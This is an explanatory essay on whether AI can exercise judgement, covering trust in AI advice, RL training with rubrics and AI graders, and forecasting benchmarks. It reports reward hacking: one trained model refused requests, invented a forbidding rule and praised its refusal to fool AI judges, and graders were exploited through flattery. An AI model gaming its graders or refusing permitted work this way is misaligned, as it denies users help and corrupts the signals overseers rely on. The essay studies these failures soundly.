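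This seems to contradict the film experiments, where people hardly resisted the advice. One possible explanation is that people defer when they have no firm opinion and resist when they do. Few people are attached to their guess about the colour of a cartoon turtle, but a doctor is more likely to be attached to a diagnosis, and an owner to a plan for a shop that took months to make. If this is right, experts will tend to use good models too little, and beginners will tend to trust bad ones too much.

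### Will machines always lack judgement?

Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, argues that people underrate how well AI could do high-level strategic thinking. He uses "AI intellectual" to mean a system that can answer questions such as which companies should replace their chief executives or how a charity should divide its money between causes. He believes developers could build useful versions with existing technology.

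He mainly argues that human judgement is weaker competition for models than it looks. The writers and forecasters he most trusts rely on public information and careful analysis, which a model can also use. He says business executives mostly spend less than a fifth of their time on strategy, so companies probably didn't choose them for outstanding strategic judgement. He also thinks people overrate their own reasoning, which would make them dismiss a system that disagreed with them.

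Gooen considers several claims about a "secret sauce" that only humans have, for example that AI can't handle deep uncertainty, can't have original ideas, or can only answer questions and never think of them. He finds none of them clearly correct, but he doesn't examine them one by one. Kirgis and colleagues found that a model's first hypotheses resembled those of the researchers, which counts against the claim that models can only answer other people's questions. Good Judgment's complaint that models write poor forecasting questions is more consistent with the claim, but a failure by today's models doesn't show that later ones will be unable to do the same task.

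People can also protect the belief by changing what they mean by judgement. When a model forecasts well, they can say that forecasting turned out to be mostly research. That may be true, but if judgement excludes everything machines learn to do, the belief becomes true by definition and useless for predicting anything. Another version of the belief is that a model can't know what the bakery owner values. She does have to tell it, but she would also have to tell her accountant.

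The essay is opinion rather than research. Gooen has spent years building tools for this kind of analysis, so he has an interest in its success. Later results support his view more on forecasting than on business plans. He accepted that people were arguably still better at tasks that are hard to verify.

He also thinks AI advice can be useful before it beats the best people's, and that beating them wouldn't necessarily make them unnecessary. A model that gives worse advice than a leading consultant could still help an owner who can't afford one.

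He thinks even excellent advice might change little, because bad decisions often come from stubbornness or conflicts of interest, and somebody has usually recommended the right course already. He guesses that improving an organisation's overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. If so, low demand for AI advice doesn't prove that people underrate it, since they may think it is good but not worth much to them.

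### Different tasks, different people

People overestimate how much time AI saves them on quick, simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that a task would take 99 seconds without AI and 43 seconds with it. It took 94 seconds without AI and 86 with it, so they expected to save 56 seconds and saved only 8. This is one of the cleanest comparisons of what people expect from AI with how it performs, but it measures speed rather than judgement.

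*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict which options a model would choose in economic decisions. They overestimated how similar its choices would be to those of people in general, and to their own in particular. People who had used AI more didn't make noticeably better predictions. The researchers show that this kind of error can lead people to delegate too much to a model, and that improving the model's choices can even leave people worse off.

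For example, suppose the bakery owner gets a result worth 80 points when she makes a decision herself. An old model's choice would be worth 50, but she thinks it would be worth 70, so she decides for herself. A new model's choice would be worth 60, but she thinks it would be worth 85, so she leaves the decision to the model and gets 60. She ends up 20 points worse off, even though the new model is 10 points better than the old one.

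Even well-informed people may have expected too little of language models in forecasting. Metaculus's forecasters thought a bot was unlikely to win the summer 2026 cup, and one did. A single surprise is weak evidence, though. In medicine, the doctors who could consult GPT-4 still scored well below it. They behaved as if they underrated it, but they may have been unable to tell when it was right.

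For most open-ended decisions, no study appears to measure both what people expect of a current model and how well it performs. These decisions include choosing between treatments, writing a business plan and picking a research project. Surveys measure whether the public thinks AI should make such decisions, and benchmarks measure how well models perform on some of them, but the two use different questions and different people. Claims that the public overrates or underrates AI on these tasks are therefore still mostly guesses.

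## Can training improve judgement where no answer can be checked?

Training has made some models better at forecasting, where answers can eventually be checked against what happened. For plans, treatments and research projects, the score used in training usually has to come from an expert's checklist, an expert's preference or another model. All of these are sometimes wrong, and models tend to learn to exploit the errors during training.

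### Eight attempts at a sum

Training on checkable answers is a kind of reinforcement learning. The model tries a task, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Suppose the task is to find the bakery's break-even sales, and the answer key says £150,000:

1. The model writes eight attempts. They differ because it chooses words partly at random.
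2. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two attempts are right.
3. The program subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each score, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. It usually also divides these numbers by the spread of the scores.
4. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that every word in the right attempts becomes slightly more likely, and every word in the wrong ones slightly less.
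5. The process repeats with thousands of other problems.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. A lucky guess earns as much credit as a sound method, but guessing rarely keeps working across thousands of problems.

The model does need to succeed on some attempts and fail on others. If all eight attempts get the same score, step 3 turns every score into zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. For a hard problem with p = 0.1, that is 43%, as Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*.

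Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check an answer almost instantly, using very little compute. Luck also has little effect on the result, because a correct answer stays correct.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this observation into a general claim, which he calls verifier's law. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he names five conditions that make a task easy to train. The bakery's break-even sum meets most of them, and the decision about a second shop meets few:

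| Condition | Break-even sum | Second shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | Only if they agree on what the owner should want |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No, at least a year |
| Many answers can be checked at once | Yes | No, each one needs a shop |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | No, luck affects sales |
| Answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed | No | Yes, by profit |

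Wei adds that the last condition matters less, because averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a finer measure. People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or tests for a computer program.

Wei supports the law by observing that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of those were easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular. His evidence therefore shows that AI does well on checkable tasks, but is much weaker evidence of how it does on others. A model might still learn some judgement from tasks that resemble hard decisions, and some tasks that look uncheckable now may prove checkable as models improve.

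### Feedback that comes late and only once

The pessimistic argument is that strategy and research fail to meet several of these conditions. A company may take three years to find out whether its strategy worked, and by then developers will have replaced the model that proposed it.

The result is also noisy. Suppose second shops succeed 60% of the time on high streets and 50% of the time in shopping centres. You would need results from about 200 shops of each kind to clearly distinguish that difference from luck. A large chain might have that many, but a government decides only once whether to join a given trade agreement, and conditions will have changed by the time it faces a similar decision.

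Developers could train a model on old decisions with known results. But they would have no results for the options nobody chose, and the model may remember how famous decisions turned out.

This argument is strong against learning strategy one decision at a time, but weaker against learning from thousands of different decisions or events together, because bad luck in some will offset good luck in others. The remedies researchers have tried either use many cases together or replace the real outcome with something that can be measured sooner.

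### Checklists as rewards

A rubric, or checklist, can substitute for an outcome. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer as a guide to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. An AI grader can then check each attempt against the list. If a checklist for the bakery's plan gives 5 points for checking the lease, 3 for staffing and 2 for saying when to close the shop, a plan that covers the lease and the closure earns 7 out of 10. The model can learn even when none of its attempts is good, because some can still score higher than others.

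Experts can supply the criteria without grading every attempt. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to reword questions so that a search engine would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 examples and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the new wording kept the names and dates, and checked that an AI grader using them ranked examples as the experts did. They combined the AI grader's score with an automatic check of the search results.

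The combined reward raised the share of groups containing attempts with different scores from 6.5% with a pass-or-fail reward to 44%, and improved search results by up to about 6%. But the test used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so it is weak evidence about tasks without known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also describes work in which mixing checkable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

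The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. Three leading models then checked the grader's decisions. The researchers counted the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met but that all three models judged unmet.

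With the weak grader on medical questions, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. A typical mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test scored with doctors' checklists, the model trained with the weak grader improved and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

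A stronger grader did not make up for an incomplete checklist. AI judges preferred the model trained with that grader to the untrained model when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model when they compared answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Because the judges were AI models, we can't be sure the untrained model was better. Still, rewarding a model for covering points can teach it to do so at the expense of other qualities.

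### What doctors prefer

Experts often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to list everything a good answer needs. In training on human preferences, people make many such choices, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts them. If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

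so an answer that scores one point more than another should win about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of new attempts that nobody has time to read.

Doctors and ordinary users don't always prefer the same answers. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers from language models, and had three doctors choose the better one. The doctors agreed with the original users only 60–64% of the time. GPT-5.1 then drafted a checklist to explain the doctors' majority choice, and other doctors corrected it.

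Training on the results raised a small model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%, slightly above the 20.8% scored by GPT-5.1 Instant, a much more capable model. The doctors' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly $2 per question. Expert judgement is therefore sometimes cheap enough to use in training, though doctors in many countries would charge far more than the $24 an hour these doctors earned.

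Those totals work out to less than six minutes of doctors' time per question, shared among several people. All three doctors made the same choice on only 55% of questions, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The model learned the majority view, which may be wrong and might be different with three other doctors. HealthBench also rewards answers that satisfy doctors' checklists, so the improvement shows that the model learned what doctors look for but doesn't show that patients would do better.

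Preferences are even less reliable where a field has no shared standard. The safety researchers who scored proposals for TASTE initially agreed on only 53% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on their first opinions would have learned little except individual tastes.

### Models that grade models

An AI grader can also score attempts without a checklist, and can reason before scoring. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained such a grader in *RLLM* and used it to train a much smaller model. Some of the training problems were mathematics problems whose answers a simple program couldn't reliably match to the answer key. A model trained on these with the program's scores got 35.7% on five mathematics tests, and one trained with the AI grader's scores got 43.2%. On a creative writing test, a model trained with the AI grader won 14.7% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, against 8.5% for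 one trained with a conventional reward model.

The mathematics result is convincing because the tests had right answers. But the grader was about 19 times as large as the model it trained, and the grader's own training labels came from a still larger model. Whitehouse and colleagues found that the best results required a grader much more capable than the student. Developers can use this method to help small models catch up, but nobody has a much stronger grader for the strongest model.

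In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested what happens when models are trained intensively to earn high scores from an AI grader. They treated the judgements of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller graders to copy them. They then used these graders to train other models. Some graders gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

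Every model trained with an immediate grader ended up hacking the reward, with its scores rising from that grader and falling from the large model. Models trained with reasoning graders could earn high scores from both, but reading their answers showed that high scores did not always mean good answers. One small model, based on Meta's Llama 3.1, had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it and add a note praising the refusal. On a popular creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, this model beat the reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above several far stronger models.

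Anyone reading these answers would have seen that they were useless, but the trick kept working on the large model even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. Not every model in the study became this good at fooling GPT-4.1. A trick that people would also miss would be more worrying, such as a plan whose confidently worded financial section hides a bad assumption. The "correct" judgements came from an AI model throughout, so the study can't show how training with human judges would have gone.

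Testing the graders on ordinary answers, as is usual, would not have revealed this danger. On those answers, an immediate grader with a checklist agreed with the large model slightly more than the best reasoning grader did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet training with it also led to reward hacking. A grader can be accurate on the answers models normally write but fail on the strange ones they learn to write during training.

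### Doctors and AI graders disagree

AI graders can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to fool them. In June 2026, 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers to real clinical questions. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had the three general models judge the same pairs and compared the resulting rankings with the doctors'.

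They ranked the four tools separately on five qualities, including accuracy and usefulness. Four tools make six pairs, so there were 30 pairs in all. The correlation they report is the share of pairs in the same order as the doctors' ranking, minus the share in the opposite order:

| AI grader | Average correlation with doctors | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
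| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three together | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

There were only four tools, so a few close results could change these figures a good deal. The graders generally agreed with the doctors about which tool was best, and the doctors often disagreed with each other about particular answers. OpenEvidence, which ranked first, also ran the survey, although the researchers who analysed it did not work for the company.

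GPT-5.5 did badly largely because it favoured its own answers, which is a serious fault in a grader that might train its own successor. Combining the three models did not help either, which suggests their errors were not independent. In training, a grader also has to compare several attempts by the same model, and these probably differ less than answers from four different products. But EuroExec's AI grader ranked six models in the same order as its experts, so agreement with experts seems to vary by task.

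### What a faulty grader costs

Simple arithmetic shows how much a grader's errors matter. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent. If you choose answers for their high scores, the expected gain in quality is

gain in score × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and error vary equally, half of the gain in score is real. If the error variance is four times as large, only a fifth is.

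For example, suppose a model writes 100 plans for the bakery, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points. The owner takes the plan with the highest score. On average, the highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these results:

| Grader | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No error | 25 | 25 |
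| Error variance equal to quality variance | 35 | 18 |
| Error variance four times quality variance | 56 | 11 |

The worst grader's scores show the biggest improvement, because noisier scores have more extreme values to choose from. A developer who looked only at the scores would pick the wrong grader. But even the worst grader improves the plans, and averaging the scores of four independent graders would cut the error variance to a quarter. That would change the results in the last row to those in the row above.

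Systematic error is worse because it doesn't average out. Suppose ending a plan with a confident summary makes the plan 2 points worse, but the grader gives 5 points extra for it. The total score rises by 3. In a single comparison, random differences between plans would usually hide this. Over 10,000 comparisons with the noisiest grader in the table, the random differences average out to about 0.3 points, so the 3-point advantage is obvious. The model will then learn to add the summary to every plan, which raises the score by 3 and lowers the quality by 2. The formula no longer applies, since the error now depends on what the model does.

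More training therefore makes random errors in grading matter less and systematic errors matter more. Using four graders instead of one does not help if all four overrate confident summaries. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the ways that models commonly exploit graders, and language models from different companies may well all overrate answers with these features.

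One defence is to let an AI grader suggest where an answer is wrong, but have something else decide. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a short biography, a critic model picks the claim most likely to be false, and an outside checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. The critic earns a reward if the claim is false, and the writer earns one if it is true. For eight-sentence biographies, this produced a factual accuracy of 0.889 with about a sixth as many checks as a method that checked every claim, which produced 0.867. The same approach could catch a wrong rent figure in a plan for a bakery, but it couldn't settle whether customers will come, because there is nowhere to look that up.

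### Practising in a simulation

A simulation can produce a year of results in minutes. It can also rerun the same situation with a different choice, which is impossible with real events, and its designer can know the true probability of each outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) used a simulated forecasting task to study how luck in the outcomes affects training.

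Replaying old news is a more realistic kind of simulation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 past events. The model forecast each event from several earlier dates, searching only articles published by then, and each forecast was scored against the outcome. This produced almost 4,000 exercises. On later events, the average Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, while giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. These scores are higher than those for yes-or-no questions because many questions had more than two possible outcomes. Training on several dates worked better than training on one, and the model became better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

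Unlike old news, a simulated shop can show a model the effects of its decisions, but its designers choose how those effects work. AutoVend had to assume how customers would react to prices, and a model trained in the simulation would learn that assumption along with any general skill. If real customers were twice as sensitive to price as assumed, training could make the model better at running the simulated shop but worse at running a real one. It is unclear how much skill would carry over from a simulated business to a real one.

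### Rewards from real events

Forecasts about real events avoid this problem. Once the outcome is known, a program can give each forecast a reward of 1 minus its squared error, so a model gets the highest reward on average by giving its honest probability. Luck makes the individual rewards noisy, but it doesn't favour a particular style of answer. In the terms of the calculation above, the grading has little systematic error, and the noise can average out over enough questions.

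Several groups have shown that training can improve a model's forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, by 27% and halved its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen. The trained model did better than a related model seven times its size. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting start-up Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and tools, training raised the score by only 3 points.

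The improvement stopped there, even though training continued. Mantic's training questions also ran until December 2025, while the test questions came from spring 2025. The model had not seen the test questions, but it may have learned later facts that revealed some of the answers.

A comparison with other models can also make a weak result look strong. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained to search for evidence before forecasting beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189. The study excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain, which made the set harder, and none of the models could see the price. Training reduced calibration error by 31%, so the model became less wrongly confident, but it didn't learn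 enough about the events to be useful to anyone who could look up the price. In an earlier experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the trained model did better, scoring 0.190, but the market price scored 0.151.

Small details of the training can also undermine the reward. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and the model's attempts are all close to 30%. Their scores will be more than twice as spread out when the event happens as when it doesn't. GRPO normally divides by this spread, so it gives less weight to cases where the event happens and pushes the forecast down towards about 16%. Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this result and leave out the division. The choice of questions matters too. In *Curating the Future*, training on unfiltered questions written from news stories made the model worse, while training on carefully selected questions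 made it better.

Developers can keep a model from seeing the outcomes in advance by training it on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's forecasts and assigns rewards once the outcomes are known. Three open models improved over successive days of this training. But the method works only for questions that resolve quickly, and training on next week's news may not teach a model much about the next decade. Rewarding a single outcome can also teach a model to write reasons that fit the outcome instead of reasons that would have justified the forecast, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

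Better forecasts would help with decisions such as the bakery owner's, which depends on how likely sales are to pass £150,000. But this training rewards the model for predictions about events, not for asking what the second shop is for or thinking of the market stall.

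## Will the ability keep growing?

Language models have become much better at forecasting since 2023, and people who predicted further gains by extrapolating the trend have so far been roughly right about the timing. There is very little comparable evidence on how models' judgements of business plans, treatments or research projects have changed, because few researchers have given the same test to several generations of models. Whether judgement as a whole will improve therefore depends on what caused the gains in forecasting and what might stop them.

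### A projection that came due

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated when language models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, which is also roughly the rate of improvement from GPT-4 (0.131, released in March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (released in February 2025). At that rate, the time needed to close the gap is

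(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years

Counting from GPT-4.5's release gives May 2026, and counting from the announcement gives January 2027. The institute fitted a straight line to the scores of successive leading models and got November 2026. It also projected a date for each kind of question. The last column shows when an AI system drew level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026:

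| Questions | Improvement per year | Projected date | 95% confidence interval | AI level by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.016 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | July 2026 |
| Dataset | 0.020 | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | May 2026 |
| Market | 0.015 | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | July 2026 |

(The overall date is later than the other two, probably because different models led on the two kinds of question.)

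All three dates were right to within about four months, closer than the wide intervals suggested. But the projection and the result concern different kinds of system. The models in the October sample had only a simple prompt and no access to news, whereas Cassi's system searches for evidence and combines several models. In September 2026, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, by the economist Tim Harford, gave Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised system, 62.8 for the public and just over 61 for ordinary language models. Specialised systems had therefore met the projection, but models without extra help had not.

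Ordinary models may be closer than those scores suggest, because most people use them with web search. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts products such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems. The specialised systems may also have caught up earlier than the table shows. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that one of them was already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in November 2025. Its developers tested it on old questions, so leaked information could have helped it, and they called ForecastBench relatively easy.

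In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI systems would overtake its professional forecasters ("Pros") by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the ten Pros. That is roughly the difference between forecasting 79.8% and 80% for an event that happened, and is far too small to show which team was better. Four of the Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the typical bot remains well behind the best.

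The earlier scores in this series show that extrapolating from a few results can mislead. In the four comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. A straight line through those scores would have predicted −30 or worse by spring 2026, when the bots actually scored −1.25. The bots and the questions change each time, and the early scores had margins of error of around ten points. The last two scores could mean that bots are levelling off at about the Pros' standard or that they are slowly overtaking them, and it will take several more seasons to tell which.

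### What the forecasters forecast

Before the October projection, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen's estimate now looks much more accurate.

The institute also asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and others. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the results from February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later, the best systems had matched the baseline, though nobody has yet shown that one is clearly better. The superforecasters' date may therefore prove about right, but the public's already looks too late.

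Some of the superforecasters who gave early dates thought that an AI win would mean little. One pointed out that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually win by chance. This is a good reason to distrust the first system to win, but a weaker reason to distrust several systems that stay near the top as more questions resolve. Another superforecaster expected the last part of the improvement to be "brutally hard", because a forecaster has to know when not to be confident on many odd kinds of question.

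Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress in general. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated progress in AI. In a later survey, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, models' benchmark results also outpaced most of the panel's near-term expectations.

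Past underestimates of AI progress don't justify moving every predicted date earlier. Forecasts of AI progress usually concern benchmarks with checkable answers, which are the tasks that developers can most easily train models to do. People who underestimated progress on mathematics tests may not underestimate progress in choosing treatments or research projects.

### Progress that nobody notices

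Models could be getting steadily better at writing business plans and still fall short of what a user needs. If she asks each new model for a plan and finds each one unusable, she may conclude that models aren't improving.

One researcher illustrated this by asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels. The judge, a small image-recognition program, sees only six pixels before picking a winner. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three tries.

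GPT-3 soon got lost. GPT-3.5 could set up a program to recognise digits but failed at other parts, such as training it on so few pixels. GPT-4 Turbo left blanks in place of the hardest code. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real debate, in one of its three attempts. Code from o3 and GPT-4.1 looked mostly right but contained subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar help its opponent. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts succeeded, including all three of GPT-5.6's.

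Someone who recorded only success or failure would have seen almost nothing until GPT-5 and then a sudden jump. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, more than two years before. Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. If a model meets each of 14 requirements with the same probability, and they are independent, its chance of meeting them all is that probability to the power of 14:

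| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

The increase from 50% to 80% is the largest in the table, but a user who needs the whole task to succeed would barely notice it. Going from 80% to 99% takes the model from nearly always failing at the whole task to usually succeeding.

The researcher adds that the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023. Every attempt was so bad that a checker would have found little to reward, so the model would have learned almost nothing, as happens when all eight attempts at a sum get the same score. Once models could do part of the task, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. On this view, some tasks look uncheckable only because models are still bad at them.

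This is convincing for code, but it may not apply to judgement, for several reasons. The experiment had already worked, so the researcher knew what a correct version contained and could be sure each requirement was a step towards it. Nobody has such a list for the bakery owner's decision. A plan that covers 13 sensible points but misjudges demand may be worse than no plan, because she might act on it. The paper also came out in 2018, and the newer models may have read more about it. Finally, the evidence comes from a single task, which one person chose and graded.

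If hidden progress in judgement were common, scores that allow for partial success should rise before users notice any improvement. The evidence is mixed. In TASTE, newer models were not reliably better at choosing between research proposals. But the test had only 92 pairs, so chance alone moves a model's score by about five percentage points, enough to hide a small gain. In the battery simulation, which scored companies on a continuous scale, several later models did worse than earlier ones. Anthropic's comparison of research choices showed an improvement, from 50% for Opus 4.7 to 60% for Mythos.

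### Does general ability carry over?

The main reason to expect better judgement is that models have become better at most things, and judgement may improve too. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested this on forecasts. They compared up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

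More capable models made better forecasts on yes-or-no questions about Freeciv games (correlation 0.45). The researchers also asked for ranges, such as an amount that a civilisation's treasury had a 90% chance of staying below. On these, more capable models did better at the shortest horizon (0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42), although the confidence interval for the latter ran from −0.72 almost to zero.

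The reversal came mostly from the top of the range. Suppose the bakery's online orders have doubled every month and now stand at £4,000. If they keep doubling for six months, they will reach £256,000 a month. One model barely notices the pattern and gives a 90% chance that orders will stay below £20,000. A more capable model recognises the doubling and puts the limit at £300,000. If q is the stated limit and y is the outcome, the usual penalty is 0.1 × (q − y) when the outcome is below the limit and 0.9 × (y − q) when it is above:

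| 90% limit | Orders level off at £15,000 | Orders reach £256,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £20,000 | 500 | 212,400 |
| £300,000 | 28,500 | 4,400 |

The capable model does far worse if growth stops, but a yes-or-no question would not show this. If asked whether orders will be above £4,000 in six months, both models would answer yes, and the capable one would probably be more confident and score better.

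But on these figures, the capable model's limit is the better one whenever the doubling has more than about a 12% chance of continuing. Merrill and colleagues, however, chose three of their real datasets (COVID-19 cases, American house prices and periods of hyperinflation) knowing that the trend had broken, so a model that allowed for continued growth was almost bound to do worse on them. The correlations on those datasets, between −0.54 and −0.67, show what happens when growth stops, but not how often models' forecasts will fail for that reason.

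Their measles data are more useful because they didn't select outbreaks by outcome. They included every usable season in each American state from 1928 to 1962, which gave 1,339 series. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (correlation 0.64) and worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). However, the models saw only unlabelled numbers, and anyone who knew the numbers described an epidemic would expect a peak. When the researchers told 23 of the models that the figures tracked an infectious disease, the correlation at twenty weeks for those models went from −0.50 to −0.08, close to no relation.

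For the forecasts of hyperinflation, a label made no difference, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about it. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. It didn't use the relevant knowledge it had, much like GPT-4 when it worked out the best order and then chose a different one.

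The researchers also tested four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on simulated epidemics that ended in a fall. Both greater size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the long-range forecasts worse. But when steady, straight-line growth was followed by a similar fall, more capable models in the main comparison forecast better (0.61). So the failure is specific to fast, accelerating growth that may reverse.

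General ability therefore carries over to forecasting, but unevenly. For most yes-or-no questions, a more capable model is the better choice. But the bakery owner deciding how much to borrow based on six months of doubling orders needs a good range, and the newest model may not give her the best one. Merrill and colleagues tested no model newer than February 2026, and most of the models wrote little or no reasoning before answering. More reasoning may not help, since the reversal in the Freeciv games was stronger among models that did reason (−0.56).

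### More research and more checking

A second argument for growth is that computers can do more of the analysis that people replace with intuition, even if their judgement doesn't improve. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen describes how this changed his mind. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

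Some of the remaining faults look easy to fix, such as AI systems still being unable to open certain web pages that people can read. He thinks others, such as misapplied probability, overconfidence and missed connections, are harder to fix, but points out that human forecasters have these faults too. His work with Preseen gives him a reason to be optimistic, though he previously published the opposite view.

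Developers can also rerun a backtest with different instructions and see how the forecasts change, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes. People can't practise this way, because they can't forget how an event turned out and try again. Leaks make backtests a less reliable test of forecasting ability, but the results may still help a developer choose between two versions of a system.

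Warren Hatch of Good Judgment expects people to keep an advantage where data are scarce and conditions are changing, because machines look backwards "by definition". People also learn from the past, so this doesn't by itself distinguish them from machines. But his practical point holds for questions on which a system can find no useful records, since more computing power doesn't create them.

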